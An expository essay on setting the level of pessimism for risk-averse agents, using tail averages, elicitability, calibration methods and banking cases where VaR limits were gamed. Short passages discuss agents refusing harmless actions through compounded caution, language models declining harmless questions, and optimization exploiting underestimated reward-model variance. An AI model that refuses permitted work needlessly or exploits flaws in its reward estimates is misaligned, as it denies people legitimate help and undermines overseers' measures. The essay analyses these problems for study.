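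A quantile is elicitable, which means a scoring rule can make the true quantile the forecaster's best answer. Suppose outcomes are written as rewards and the forecaster has to name the value with 5% of outcomes below it. The penalty is 0.95 for each point by which an outcome falls below the forecast and 0.05 for each point by which it lands above. Raising the forecast slightly increases the penalty for outcomes below it and reduces the penalty for those above. These effects balance, and the expected penalty is lowest, when exactly 5% of outcomes lie below the forecast.

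Gneiting proved that no scoring function does this for the tail average. A small example shows why. Take q = 50% and two markets, A and B, then let a coin toss decide which market the outcome comes from:

| Outcome | Market A | Market B | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0% | 25% | 12.5% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| +1 | 0% | 75% | 37.5% |
| Tail average | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |

If a suitable scoring function existed, a forecast of 0 would have a lower average penalty than −0.25 in both market A and market B. The average penalty under the coin toss is halfway between the penalties in the two markets, so 0 would have the lower penalty there too. But the correct forecast for the coin toss is −0.25, so no suitable scoring function exists.

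This result became an argument against the 2013 reform. Paul Embrechts, a mathematician at ETH Zürich, said in *Mooted VAR substitute cannot be back-tested, says top quant* that the tail average could not be properly backtested and that the Committee should keep VaR. Chen concluded that regulators had to choose between a coherent measure and one they could test reliably.

The choice turned out to be less stark. *What is the best risk measure in practice?* (2013) shows that a forecaster can first estimate the quantile and then the average loss beyond it, which is an ordinary mean and easy to score. Fissler and Ziegel (2015), in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle*, proved the stronger result that VaR and the tail average are elicitable as a pair.

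One of their scores uses the formula for the tail average from Brown and colleagues' robot work. Let v be the forecast of VaR, e the forecast of the tail average and x the outcome, all written as rewards. Define

h = v − (1/q) × max(v − x, 0).

The average of h, written H, is the expression that the earlier formula maximizes. It is highest when v is the true VaR, and it then equals the true tail average. The score is exp(e) × (e − h − 1), plus an ordinary quantile score for v. It works as follows:

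1. For any given v, the average of the first part is exp(e) × (e − H − 1). Its slope in e is exp(e) × (e − H), so the lowest penalty comes at e = H.
2. At that point the average is −exp(H), which falls as H rises. The forecaster therefore does best by choosing the v that makes H as high as possible, which is the true VaR.
3. With that v, H is the true tail average, so the best e is the true tail average too.

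According to *Verification of internal risk measure estimates* (2014), the elicitability argument against the tail average has now "fallen by the wayside".

Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting (2015), in *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk*, also point out that a supervisor needs elicitability to compare models, but not to check whether a single model is right. They argue that comparison is more useful. In one simulation, the average return changes from day to day. A crude model ignores the change and uses the long-run distribution, while a better one uses each day's average. Traditional tests often accept the crude model because it has the right number of breaches in the long run. A test that compares the two models' scores can detect the difference.

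In a comparative test, the supervisor must also decide who has the burden of proof. The supervisor can accept the bank's model unless it is clearly worse than a standard one, or reject it unless it is clearly better. Fissler and colleagues compare the stricter rule to drug trials in which a company must show that its product is superior.

The 2013 proposal still tested VaR, in large part because the tail average was calibrated to a period of market stress. Hull and White explain that testing a stressed model would require a second period of similar stress, which banks don't have. A year of ordinary data doesn't help much either, since only about six days fall in the tail at 97.5%. Supervisors therefore test a one-day VaR based on recent prices but set capital with a quite different measure, a stressed tail average over longer periods.

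### What an agent does not get to see

These tests all compare a forecast with what happened. A bank learns its profit or loss each evening, but a robot gets no such figure from its owner after crossing the gray ground. A designer can ask for ratings and count a breach whenever a rating is worse than the robot's VaR. But the test will miss any mistake that the new ratings share with the ratings the robot learned from, just as an ensemble does not reveal errors that all its members share.

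The breach count also assumes that each day is independent, which is only roughly true for a bank and false for an agent with one owner. On the gray ground, VaR at 95% is −40. If the true value of b is −500, every crossing is a breach, and otherwise none is. After 250 crossings the count will be either 0 or 250, so the designer gets only one independent observation from the whole year.

A manufacturer with robots in 250 different homes could run a test more like the banks'. If its hypotheses describe how owners differ, each home is a separate case, and the manufacturer can check whether about 5% of owners mind the crossing more than the robot's VaR implies. The test would depend on owners noticing the damage and reporting it accurately.

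## Choosing the level for an agent

Nobody has a formula for the right level of pessimism. *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization for Long-Term Contract vs. Spot Allocation Decisions* (2025), a study of electricity markets, combines the average with the tail average, as Brown and colleagues do, and notes that there is "no clear rule" for setting either alpha or lambda. A designer can still work back from the stakes, look for a bend in the trade-off curve, tie the level to another setting, calibrate it on past cases, ask a person, or adopt a convention. Working back from the stakes requires only arithmetic, so it makes sense to try it first.

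### Working back from the stakes

The break-even level is the level at which two actions have the same score. For the gray ground, a tail wider than 60% contains the four lower hypotheses and part of the one worth +50. The four lower ones contribute −25 − 2 + 0 + 12 = −15, and the rest of the tail contributes 50 × (q − 0.6). Dividing by q gives

tail average = (−15 + 50(q − 0.6))/q = 50 − 45/q.

If going round loses nothing, the robot crosses only if q is above 45/50, or 90%, where crossing breaks even. If going round loses 30 points, the tail average only has to be above −30, which happens at a smaller q. The tail then ends partway through the hypothesis worth +40, so its average is (−27 + 40(q − 0.3))/q = 40 − 39/q. This equals −30 at q = 39/70, or about 56%.

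With a blend at q = 5%, the tail average is −500 and crossing scores 5λ − 500(1 − λ) = 505λ − 500. Crossing beats a detour that loses nothing when λ is above 500/505 ≈ 0.990, and it beats a detour that loses 30 when λ is above 470/505 ≈ 0.931.

| Loss from going round | Robot crosses if q is above | Robot crosses if λ is above (q = 5%) | 1/q at break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 0.990 | 1.1 |
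| 30 | 56% | 0.931 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 27% | 0.792 | 3.7 |
| 270 | 10% | 0.455 | 10 |

The last column gives the largest factor by which the tail average's adversary may multiply any probability, which offers one way to choose q. A designer who thinks each probability could be too low by at most a factor of two would set q at 50%. The robot would then cross if the detour loses 100 points and take the detour if that loses 30.

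Sometimes the designer doesn't need to choose a precise level. If the detour loses 100, for example, the robot crosses whether the level is 30% or 60%.

The designer can also ask the owner how long a detour is worth taking to avoid the gray ground. An owner who would give up at most 100 points has in effect chosen q = 27%, or a blend with λ = 0.79 and q = 5%. But these two settings agree only about the gray ground. The shortcut across the flower border gains 1 point with probability 0.96 and otherwise loses 100. It scores about −14 with q = 27% and about −19 with the blend. If the alternative loses 16 points, the robot with q = 27% takes the shortcut and the robot with the blend doesn't. A designer should therefore check a level against several decisions before relying on it.

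The robot's behaviour changed more gradually with λ in Javed and colleagues' gray-ground test than in this two-route version. Their robot drove straight through the gray ground at high values of λ, partly avoided it at 0.45, and avoided it almost entirely at low values. It lost points for taking a longer path and could choose how much gray ground to touch, so the break-even values above don't apply directly to it.

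### Looking for a bend in the trade-off curve

A designer who can compute policies at many levels can plot the average return against the tail average and look for the point where extra safety starts to require much larger losses in average return. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2017), in *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models*, provide some theory for this approach. They study decisions based on a limited sample of outcomes, with a setting δ that acts like a variance penalty when it is small. As δ rises from zero, the variance of the reward falls roughly in proportion to δ, but the loss in average reward grows roughly in proportion to δ². A little caution therefore reduces variance with very little loss in average reward, because the average is nearly flat around the decision that maximizes it.

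In one test, they chose a portfolio of ten assets using only 50 months of returns. Setting δ to 3 cut the estimated variance by 42% and lowered expected utility by 0.07%. Above 5, the gains shrank and the losses grew, and they judged a value between 2 and 5 reasonable. They estimated the curve by resampling. A program draws new data sets from the original one, finds the cautious decision for each, and scores that decision on the original data.

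This first step sacrifices little of the average only if the agent can adjust its behaviour in small amounts with a smoothly diminishing effect. On the gray ground with a free detour, the robot can only mix two routes. If it crosses with probability p, its average is 5p and its tail average at q = 10% is −270p. Every point of average it gives up improves the tail average by 54 points, so the trade-off curve is a straight line.

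Even a curve with a bend may not have it in a definite place. According to *Pareto sensitivity, most-changing sub-fronts, and knee solutions* (2025), a "knee" is a point where a small improvement in one objective means a large deterioration in another. *Balancing the exploration-exploitation trade-off in active learning for surrogate model-based reliability analysis* (2025) uses a more mechanical definition, which rescales both axes to run from 0 to 1 and picks the point farthest from the line between the two ends. Consider five policies, from the least cautious to the most:

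| Policy | Average given up | Improvement in tail average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 45 |
| C | 3 | 70 |
| D | 6 | 90 |
| E | 10 | 100 |

The point farthest from the line between A and E is C. If the designer never computes E, the line runs from A to D and the farthest point is B. If the designer adds an even more cautious policy that gives up 30 points for an improvement of 110, the farthest point is D. Which point is farthest therefore depends on how extreme a policy the designer included.

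If the designer instead picks the point where the curve turns most sharply, the choice depends on the scale of the axes. That point is D when one unit has the same length on both axes, but it is B if the designer compresses the tail axis by a factor of ten to fit the plot on a page.

Statisticians face this problem when choosing how many groups to divide a data set into. The usual advice is to plot the error against the number of groups and look for an "elbow", or bend, in the curve. Schubert (2022) shows in *Stop using the elbow criterion for k-means* that the plot looks much the same for data with three clear groups and for data with none. For a data set with 25 groups, one popular elbow-finding program gave 8 when the plot stopped at 50 groups and 10 when it stopped at 100. Schubert notes that Robert Thorndike, usually credited with the method, had himself imagined readers questioning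 his units.

A designer can also skip the curve and keep whichever level scores best. *Robust Data-driven Prescriptiveness Optimization* (2023) tries a list of tail levels and keeps the one that does best on validation data. *Robust Policy Learning over Multiple Uncertainty Sets* (2022) compares tail shares of 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% on a robot peg-insertion task and finds that 50% works best. But the best level can depend on the score. In Gotoh and colleagues' portfolio test, every positive δ lowered the average reward, so a designer who scored by the average would have chosen no pessimism.

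### Tying the level to another setting

Language-model developers already choose a number β that sets how strongly training keeps a model close to its original behaviour. Hahami and colleagues' formula, k = 1/(2β), would determine the variance penalty k from β, so developers would have nothing further to tune.

One advantage of the formula is that it keeps the units consistent. Multiplying all rewards by ten requires multiplying β by ten to get the same behaviour, and the formula then divides k by ten, as it should. Another advantage is that it increases pessimism when β is small, which is when training can move the model far from familiar answers.

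But Hahami and colleagues note that this β and the adversary's β "need not coincide", and they allow a free factor c between the two, which gives k = 1/(2cβ). The designer then has to choose c instead of k. Experience suggests c can be far from 1. Coste and colleagues trained with k = 0.1 and found that a β of 0.01 was enough to stop over-optimization. At that β, the formula gives k = 50 when c = 1, so c would have to be 500 to match their setting.

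The formula also assumes that the spread of the reward model's scores is accurate and roughly bell-shaped. If the spread of an ensemble's scores is too small, tuning k freely can partly correct for it, but a k fixed by the formula can't. Developers may also raise β for unrelated reasons, such as preserving a model's writing style, and the formula would then make the model less cautious about its reward. The formula can't be used for a robot trained without the penalty that β controls.

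### Calibrating on past cases

A designer who has a record of past cases with known outcomes can estimate what each level of pessimism would have achieved. Zhou and Zhu (2025) do this for uncertainty sets of different sizes in *Calibrating Decision Robustness via Inverse Conformal Risk Control*. The program plans for the worst outcome in the set, so a larger set makes the decision more cautious. For each size, they estimate how often the true outcome falls outside the set, and the regret, which is how much worse the decision was than the best one in hindsight.

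With n past cases, their upper estimate of either quantity is at most

n/(n + 1) × (average in the past cases) + B/(n + 1),

where B is the largest value it can take. The last term treats the next case as if it will be as bad as possible. If the outcome fell outside the set in 5 of 50 cases, the estimate is 6/51, or about 12%. If it never did, the estimate is still 1/51, or about 2%, so a designer who wants to certify a 1% miss rate with this formula needs at least 99 cases. Regret needs many more when losses can be large. On the gray ground the largest regret is 500, so with 50 cases the last term alone adds almost 10 points, twice the average gain from crossing.

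Zhou and Zhu used four standard problems, including portfolio choice and finding the shortest path, to test the usual practice of fixing the miss rate at 5%. All three versions of that practice rarely missed the outcome but had high regret. Using the full curve of misses against regret led to levels closer to the best trade-off, once the researchers had specified how to weigh the two. The method measures the trade-off accurately, but the designer still has to decide how much regret to accept for fewer misses.

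The guarantee holds for a level fixed in advance. A designer who looks at the curve and then picks a level that looks good is likely to pick one that did well by chance in that sample. Zhou and Zhu's remedy is to split the data, choose the level with one half, and report its performance on the other.

The method also assumes that the order of the cases carries no information, so the next case is of the same kind as the past ones. This is a strong assumption for an agent that searches for high-scoring actions. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) trains a reward model to give an interval for each answer, adjusts the intervals on held-out data, and gives less weight in training to answers with wide intervals. Its coverage theorem makes the same assumption about new answers. But as training changes the language model, its answers become less like the held-out ones, and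 the intervals may then miss more often than they should.

Even without drift, coverage that holds only on average (the weaker kind, as Simeone notes) can hide failures in the cases that matter. Suppose 95% of cases are ordinary and the interval is right in 99% of them, while the other 5% are strange and it is right in only 19% of those. Overall coverage meets the 95% target, but the interval is wrong in about four out of five strange cases.

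The biggest obstacle is that Zhou and Zhu's method requires the true outcome of every past case. For an uncertain objective, the designer usually has only owners' verdicts on particular actions.

### Asking a person to choose

Few people can say what tail share they prefer, but most can choose between two gambles. Suppose someone can either accept the uncertain gray ground or lose exactly 100 points to avoid it. A person with q = 10% values the gray ground at −270 and avoids it, while a person with q = 30% values it at −90 and accepts it. If avoiding it meant losing only 30 points, both would avoid it, so we couldn't tell them apart by their choices.

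Liu, Liu and Wei (2026), in *A Noise-Robust Elicit-to-Optimize Framework for Distortion Riskmetrics via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn such questions into a procedure. A distortion riskmetric reweights outcomes by rank, as Buchak's rule does, and the family includes VaR, the tail average and the plain average. The procedure works as follows:

1. The designer lists a limited number of candidate attitudes and gives them equal probabilities.
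2. The program usually asks the question that best separates the two leading candidates. Occasionally it separates a random pair instead, so that it doesn't settle too early.
3. After each answer, it raises the probability of the candidates that agree with the choice and lowers that of the others.
4. It stops when the probabilities settle down, or after a fixed number of questions.

The method allows for inconsistent answers, since people get tired or barely care which option they get. Suppose the program treats an answer as right 80% of the time, so each answer shifts the odds between two candidates by a factor of four. If eight answers favour one candidate and two favour the other, the odds are 4⁶, or about 4,000, to 1 in favour of the first.

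The researchers prove that the probability of the right candidate approaches 1 almost exponentially fast, provided it is on the list and the person does better than guessing. But their bound is very loose. With ten candidates, answers that are right 80% of the time, a random pair in one of every ten questions, and 95% confidence, it becomes informative only after about 200 million questions. The bound is based only on the random questions, so the procedure should need far fewer in practice.

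Similar attitudes to risk are hard to tell apart, because a question's power to distinguish them shrinks with the square of the difference between them. The researchers therefore recommend a short list of clearly different types, such as conservative, moderate and aggressive drivers. Such a list is enough to rule out large mistakes, but not to choose between levels of 95% and 97.5%. Their sample question also describes each portfolio's losses in steps of 10% of probability, so its answers reveal little about a person's attitude to a one-in-a-thousand disaster. A person's attitude to losing money may also not carry over to a ruined lawn or an injured pedestrian, and whose attitude the agent should adopt is a separate question.

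### Adopting a convention

A designer can instead use a conventional level of 95% or 97.5%, as banks and statisticians do. A convention requires no data and prevents the designer from choosing whichever level makes a favourite policy look best. It also lets outsiders compare agents that build hypotheses the same way.

Its weakness is that the same percentage can mean very different things. In Gotoh and colleagues' portfolio test, the conventional levels of 90%, 95% and 99% corresponded to values of δ from about 55 to 63, more than ten times the range they considered reasonable. On the gray ground, a tail share of 5% or 2.5% contains only the worst hypothesis, so the robot would accept any detour that loses less than 500 points. Banks used their percentages with a ten-day horizon, a multiplier and a yearly count of breaches, all of which are missing if a designer borrows only the percentage.

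| Way of choosing | What the designer needs | What it assumes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stakes | hypotheses on one scale and a judgement about a few trades | other decisions are similar | several settings fit the same judgement |
| Trade-off curve | policies computed at many levels | the bend marks a good bargain | the bend moves or doesn't exist |
| Tie to β | a well-chosen β and accurate spreads | both settings should move together | developers choose β for other reasons |
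| Past cases | known outcomes | new cases resemble old ones | the true reward stays hidden |
| Elicitation | a person's choices between gambles | the attitude is on the list and carries over | similar attitudes look alike |
| Convention | nothing | one percentage suits different tasks | the effect depends on the hypotheses |

The stakes are the best starting point for most agents, because the designer can see which decisions a different level of pessimism would change. Past cases are the best check when their outcomes are known. A convention is most useful as a fallback, or when people who don't trust one another need a common rule.

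### One level for a vacuum cleaner and a car

Brown and colleagues want the level of pessimism to reflect the risks of each application, and they support this by comparing a car with a vacuum cleaner. But if the rewards already reflect how much is at stake in each task, the same level can produce careful driving and relaxed vacuuming.

Suppose a car that drives on towards an unknown object has a 1% chance of losing 1,000 points, while slowing down loses 1. Driving on loses 10 points on average, so the car slows down at every tail share q, even with no pessimism. Suppose a robot that vacuums an unfamiliar pattern has a 1% chance of losing 20 points, while skipping it loses 1. Vacuuming scores −0.2/q when q is above 1%. This is better than −1 when q is above 20%, so the robot then cleans the pattern. A tail share of 50% would suit both machines.

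This stops working if the designer rescales the rewards for each task separately, for example with Brown and colleagues' scaling of the feature weights, because rescaling removes the difference between a loss of 1,000 and a loss of 20. The designer then has to account for that difference by setting the level of pessimism separately for each task.

A single agent can also use caution inefficiently if its level varies between tasks. Suppose a robot uses λ = 0.8 in the garden and λ = 0.2 in the kitchen, with the same units for both. It could refuse to give up a point of average return in the garden to raise its tail average by 3.9 points, then give up a point in the kitchen to raise it by only 0.25. Using the same λ and q for both would avoid this.

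The better reason to vary the level is that the designer trusts some probabilities more than others. 1/q limits how far the adversary can raise a probability, so a small q suits a guessed prior and a large q suits a well-tested one. A car maker with millions of recorded journeys might be less pessimistic about familiar obstacles than a vacuum maker is about carpets. The car would still drive carefully, because the losses in its reward function are so large.

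### Whether the level should fall as evidence comes in

An agent with a fixed level already becomes less cautious as it learns. Suppose new evidence makes the worst gray-ground hypothesis ten times less likely relative to the others, so its probability falls from 5% to about 0.5%. The tail average at q = 10% rises from −270 to about −47. A robot that faces a 100-point detour will now cross, even though q is still 10%. Raising q as well because the robot knows more would count the same evidence twice.

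In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) study a rule that makes an agent less cautious as evidence counts against the theories that predict more harm. For each of its theories of the world, the agent multiplies the theory's posterior probability by the probability of harm the theory predicts for an action. It then uses the prediction of the theory with the highest product as its estimate of the risk. For example, one theory might have a posterior of 90% and predict a 1% chance of harm, while another has a posterior of 10% and predicts a 50% chance. The products are 0.009 and 0.05, so the agent treats the risk as 50%. If evidence lowers the second theory's posterior to 1% and raises the first's to 99%, the products become 0.0099 and 0.005, and the agent treats the risk as 1%.

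If the observations are independent draws from the true theory, and that theory is on the list, then after enough observations the rule provably never understates the true risk. The proof gives no number for how many observations are enough. When the data aren't independent, a fixed cut-off can keep the true theory in consideration at all times with high probability, but only if the cut-off is below a bound that depends on the true theory's prior probability, which nobody knows. A lower cut-off makes the guarantee more secure but allows more false alarms.

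The proof for independent data also requires every pair of theories to predict different observations. Reward hypotheses often fail this condition. For example, b = 50 and b = −500 predict the same demonstrations when all of them take place on white ground. A schedule that relaxes the level with the amount of data would then make the robot bolder about the gray ground without any evidence about it.

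A designer might reasonably raise q when tests show that the agent's probabilities have been accurate for that kind of decision, because this is new information about how far to trust them. By the same reasoning, the designer should lower q again when the agent moves to a new house or a new kind of task.

### How repeated cautious choices add up

A level of pessimism that seems sensible for one decision can be far too cautious for a thousand decisions. Suppose a small shortcut gains 1 point with probability 0.99 and loses 20 points otherwise. It gains 0.79 points on average, but its tail average at q = 5% is (−0.2 + 0.04)/0.05 = −3.2, so a pessimistic robot refuses it.

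Suppose the robot meets 1,000 such shortcuts a year, and its uncertainty about what the owner wants is independent for each one. Taking all of them gains 790 points on average, with a standard deviation of about 66, and the tail average for the whole year is about +650. A robot that judges each shortcut separately refuses them all and gives up a nearly certain gain.

If all 1,000 cases depend on the same doubt about the owner, the tail average for the year is −3,200, and refusing every time is consistent with the chosen level. The designer therefore has to know which doubts the decisions share, and apply the measure to the total over a year or the whole task.

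Judging decisions one at a time can also be too lax. If each of 20 independent actions has a 5% chance of going wrong, the chance that at least one does is 64%. To keep the chance of any failure in 1,000 actions below 1%, each action needs a failure rate of about 0.001%.

Repeated caution can also keep an agent from learning whether the caution is necessary. A robot that always goes round the gray ground never sees how the owner reacts to tyre marks on it, so the robot stays as uncertain as it was on the first day. Unless somebody asks the owner or reviews the robot's choices, it will keep taking the same detour.

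### Revising a level without seeing the true reward

Owners notice a ruined lawn but not the extra minute a robot spends going round it, so they mostly complain about damage. A designer who responds only to complaints will therefore make the agent steadily more cautious. The banks' count of breaches has the same bias, since too many losses raise the requirement, but the count leaves out business that a bank needlessly refused.

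An audit can correct this if it includes a random sample of the actions the agent avoided. For a household robot, the designer could show the owner both detours and crossings and ask which they would have preferred. For a language model, the sample should include harmless questions that the model declined to answer.

A designer can use the break-even table to narrow the range of levels with each correction. Suppose the owner says the robot was wrong to go round when the detour lost 100 points. If the owner is judging the risk as the robot saw it, q should be above 27%. If the owner also says the robot was wrong to cross when the detour would have lost 30 points, q should be below 56%. Corrections are sometimes inconsistent, so the designer could weigh them with the kind of update that Liu, Liu and Wei use for choices between gambles.

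Many corrections are about the objective rather than the level. An owner who says "you should have crossed, I don't care about that grass" has given evidence about b, and the robot should update its hypotheses without changing q. To learn about the level, the designer has to ask whether the choice was reasonable given what the robot knew at the time. People find this hard to judge once they know the outcome, so it is better to ask before revealing it.

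Counts of needless refusals need a similar adjustment. Suppose a manufacturer has robots in 100 homes, the gray-ground probabilities describe how the owners differ, and every robot takes a free detour. About 70 owners would have preferred the robot to cross, even if the probabilities and the level are what the manufacturer intended. Those 70 lose about 46 points each, or 3,200 in total. Another 10 avoid losses averaging 270 points, or 2,700 in total. The net loss is 500 points, or 5 per home, and the manufacturer can decide whether protecting those 10 homes is worth it. If 90 owners had objected instead of 70, the hypotheses would probably be too pessimistic, and the manufacturer should correct them before changing q.

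A clean record is weak evidence for relaxing the level. If 5% of owners would be furious about the crossing, an audit of 50 homes has an 8% chance of including none of them. The manufacturer can at least follow Zhou and Zhu's advice to choose a new level using half of the audited homes and check it on the other half.

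## How a fixed level gets gamed

Every method of choosing a level starts from decisions the designer already has in mind. Once the level becomes a fixed limit, it also affects which decisions come up. Banks knew exactly which losses the 99% rule counted, so they could choose their trades accordingly. In 2013 the Basel Committee said one weakness of its own rule was that it had "incentivised banks to take on tail risk".

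### Losses just past the quantile

Suppose a bank sells a contract that works like insurance. Every ten days, the bank has a 99.1% chance of earning 1 million and a 0.9% chance of losing 150 million, so it loses about 0.36 million per period on average. But the contract's 99% VaR is a gain of 1 million, so the contract requires no capital. The bank has a 79% chance of going a full year without a payout, in which case it reports a profit of 26 million.

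Raising the level to 99.5% would catch this contract. But the bank could then insure a rarer event for the same premium, with a 0.4% chance of losing 337.5 million. The expected payout is the same, and VaR at 99.5% again shows a gain. The tail average at 97.5% is a loss of about 53 million for both contracts, so switching to the rarer event doesn't help the bank.

A VaR limit can make the worst losses larger even when the investor dislikes risk and isn't trying to evade the rule. *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management* (Basak and Shapiro, 2001) studies an investor who maximizes expected utility under a limit on the probability that final wealth falls below a floor. The investor insures against moderately bad outcomes but not the worst ones, because those are the most expensive to insure.

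For example, an investor with 100 to spend buys promises of payment in three possible states of the economy. The VaR rule requires the investor's wealth to be at least 90 with 99% probability.

| State | Probability | Price of a promise to pay 1 | Wealth, no limit | Wealth, VaR limit | Wealth, limit on expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 80% | 0.64 | 125 | 115 | 113 |
| Middling | 19% | 0.285 | 67 | 90 | 90 |
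| Worst | 1% | 0.075 | 13.3 | 12.2 | 23.3 |

With logarithmic utility and no limit, the investor spends 80 on the good state, 19 on the middling one and 1 on the worst. The VaR rule forces the investor to spend more on the middling state and less on the other two, so wealth in the worst state falls from 13.3 to 12.2. The last column shows the result of replacing the VaR rule with a cap of 5 on what it would cost today to cover every shortfall below 90. That cost depends on the size of the shortfalls, so the investor has to buy some protection in the worst state too.

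Basak and Shapiro prove that this pattern holds in a standard market model with a continuous range of states. Their result assumes a single VaR limit on wealth at the end of the period, whereas banks recalculate VaR at least daily. *The importance of dynamic risk constraints for limited liability operators* (Armstrong, Brigo and Tse, 2020) reports that Cuoco and colleagues found in 2008 that a continually recalculated limit can reduce risk-taking in every state. How often a supervisor applies the limit can therefore matter as much as its level.

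### A trader who doesn't bear the losses

The tail average detects the insurance contract, but it fails against someone who bears only a small part of a very large loss. A trader loses a job and perhaps a reputation whether the loss is 100 million or 10 billion. Armstrong and Brigo (2017), in *Optimizing S-shaped utility and implications for risk management*, prove that in many standard market models, a limit on the tail average doesn't reduce the best expected utility such a trader can achieve.

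The proof uses contracts that almost always pay a little but very rarely lose a huge amount. At the 97.5% level, a 0.1% chance of losing 100 million adds 4 million to the tail average, and so does a 0.001% chance of losing 10 billion. But buyers pay more per unit of expected loss for protection against the rarer, deeper crash, and the trader's personal loss is about the same in both cases. The trader therefore does best by selling protection against ever rarer and larger disasters.

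*The ineffectiveness of coherent risk measures* (2019) traces the problem to positive homogeneity, one of the four axioms for a coherent measure. If a position costs nothing, has no measured risk and might pay off, then a position a million times as large has no measured risk either. The paper finds the same failure outside idealised markets. Armstrong and Brigo show that a limit based on an ordinary risk-averse utility function can work, because under such a function a loss of 10 billion is more than a hundred times as bad as a loss of 100 million.

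Continuous checking can help here too. Armstrong and colleagues show that it caps the trader's position if the limit is strict enough relative to the asset's return per unit of risk. But if the trader can also deal in options, the limit can fail again, because the trader can pass every check by repeatedly replacing one short-lived risky contract with another.

An agent that maximizes a tail average differs from this trader because every extra point of loss in the tail lowers its score. An agent is more like the trader when the designer trains it on an ordinary reward and adds the tail average as a separate limit. If a simulated robot's run ends when it breaks something, a small breakage and a catastrophe lower its reward equally, so the robot has the trader's incentives even without a bonus.

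### Changing the model instead of the trades

A bank can also keep the same trades and report less risk. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng looked for this in 497 quarterly observations from 16 large banks in the United States, Canada and Europe between 2002 and 2013 (*The strategic under-reporting of bank risk*, 2017). They counted breaches of each bank's own 99% VaR. An accurate model should produce about 0.63 breaches a quarter however much risk the bank takes, because a riskier bank reports a higher VaR.

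A bank that is short of capital has a reason to underreport its risk, because a low VaR reduces the capital it must hold now, while the penalty for breaches comes later, if at all. Begley and colleagues compared each bank with its own average and removed changes that affected all banks in the same quarter. When a bank's equity was one standard deviation lower, it had 1.17 more breaches in the next quarter, more than twice the overall average of 0.54. The effect was stronger for banks with large trading operations and when the whole financial system was under stress.

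To test whether weak banks simply had worse models during the crisis, the researchers compared banks on either side of the boundary between the supervisors' green and yellow zones. A bank with four breaches in the past year has a strong reason to avoid a fifth, while a bank with five has already incurred much of the penalty. Banks just above the boundary had almost five times as many breaches in the next quarter as banks just below it. A bank with a bad model is also more likely to be above the boundary and to keep having breaches, which weakens this comparison. But low equity also predicted breaches more strongly just above the boundary, and reported VaR responded less to recent market volatility when equity was low. These results make deliberate under-reporting the more likely explanation, though they can't establish any particular bank's motive.

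Banks under-reported only some of the time. Between 2002 and 2006 they averaged only 0.09 breaches a quarter, so their VaR was too high if anything. The average rose to 1.52 in 2007–2009, when capital was scarce.

In *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks*, Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova identify some of the choices that give banks this freedom. The risk that banks reported differed systematically with the simulation method, the holding period and the length of the price history they used. Banks with little equity tended to choose the less conservative methods.

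### The new model at JPMorgan

JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion in 2012 on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers repay. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reconstructed the events from nearly 90,000 documents in *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013). The bank's Chief Investment Office made the trades. It invested the bank's spare deposits and had a value-at-risk (VaR) limit of $95 million at 95% confidence.

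In January 2012 the office exceeded its limit and pushed the whole bank over the bank-wide limit. Managers raised both limits temporarily, and at the end of the month the bank approved a new VaR model for the office. For 27 January, the old model gave a VaR of $132 million and the new one gave $66 million. Somebody recommended lowering the office's limit to $70 million to match, but the bank left it at $95 million.

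By the end of March, the traders had tripled the portfolio from $51 billion to $157 billion, measured by the net face value of the contracts. The new model showed no breach, but the old model would have shown one continuously. On 6 April, the old model would have given a VaR of $192 million, compared with $68 million under the new model. If losses are normally distributed, halving a 95% VaR has the same effect as lowering the confidence level to 79%, although the official level stayed at 95% throughout.

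The bank denied that it had changed the model to give its traders more room. It told the subcommittee that the work had taken more than a year, that new Basel rules had prompted it, and that the old model overstated risk. The model's designer said the size of the drop surprised him. The subcommittee cites emails and calls in which staff treated new models as a way to reduce reported risk and required capital. Mistakes also contributed to the drop. The designer entered data into spreadsheets by hand, and a calculation error probably halved the measured volatility. The bank went back to the old model in May.

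Whether the people involved were calculating, sincere or careless, the figure would have come out lower. The subcommittee found no sign that the bank's model reviewers questioned why it had fallen so far. A model that doubled the office's VaR would have stopped its trading and attracted much more attention.

Another measure, which estimated with 99% confidence the most the portfolio could lose in a highly stressed year, gave $6.3 billion for late February, close to the eventual loss. A risk manager wrote that the numbers looked like "garbage". The model's designer then proposed dividing the positions between two capital formulas in whichever way gave the lowest total. He described this as "automatically finding the best results of an immensely arbitrary and complicated formula", and the bank let him design the initial division.

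### What the tail average leaves open

The tail average would not have prevented any of this. JPMorgan's main "95% VaR" was already a tail average. According to its supervisor, it averaged the worst 33 of the past 264 days. The subcommittee doesn't state whether the office's new model worked the same way. Either way, an error that halves volatility also halves the tail average. With normal losses, halving a 97.5% tail average has the same effect as lowering its level to about 70%.

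Basing the measure on a stressed year also requires choosing the year. The Basel Committee specified a method for this after it found that banks' modelling choices produced very different capital requirements. But the method can only pick from past years, and an asset that has had no bad year since 2005 looks safe in every year it could pick. That makes the asset attractive to a bank that wants to hold less capital.

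Banks also had some freedom over which rules applied. They decided for themselves which assets they intended to trade, and similar risks could require very different amounts of capital depending on that decision. The Committee concluded that this had left the rules open to arbitrage before and during the crisis.

### Search favours underestimated risk

A risk limit can also fail when nobody tries to evade it. Maymin and Maymin (2012), in *Any Regulation of Risk Increases Risk*, imagine 1,000 securities with identical true risk and 60 monthly returns for each. By chance, about ten of them will look at least 20% less risky than they are. If capital requirements depend on measured risk, those ten will require the least capital, so banks will favour them. This is the optimizer's curse applied to estimates of risk instead of value.

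The paper's title claims far more than this. A bank that holds capital against 80% of its true risk is still safer than the same bank with no capital. The paper argues more convincingly that banks with the same data will choose the same ten securities and then lose money together.

The effect is much larger for a small ensemble of reward models. Suppose five models score 1,000 answers, the true variance of each answer's scores is 1, and the errors are independent and normally distributed. About ten answers will have an estimated variance below 0.075. A variance penalty almost disappears for those answers, so a search for the highest penalized score will favour them. Raising k strengthens this preference because it gives more weight to the inaccurate variance estimates.

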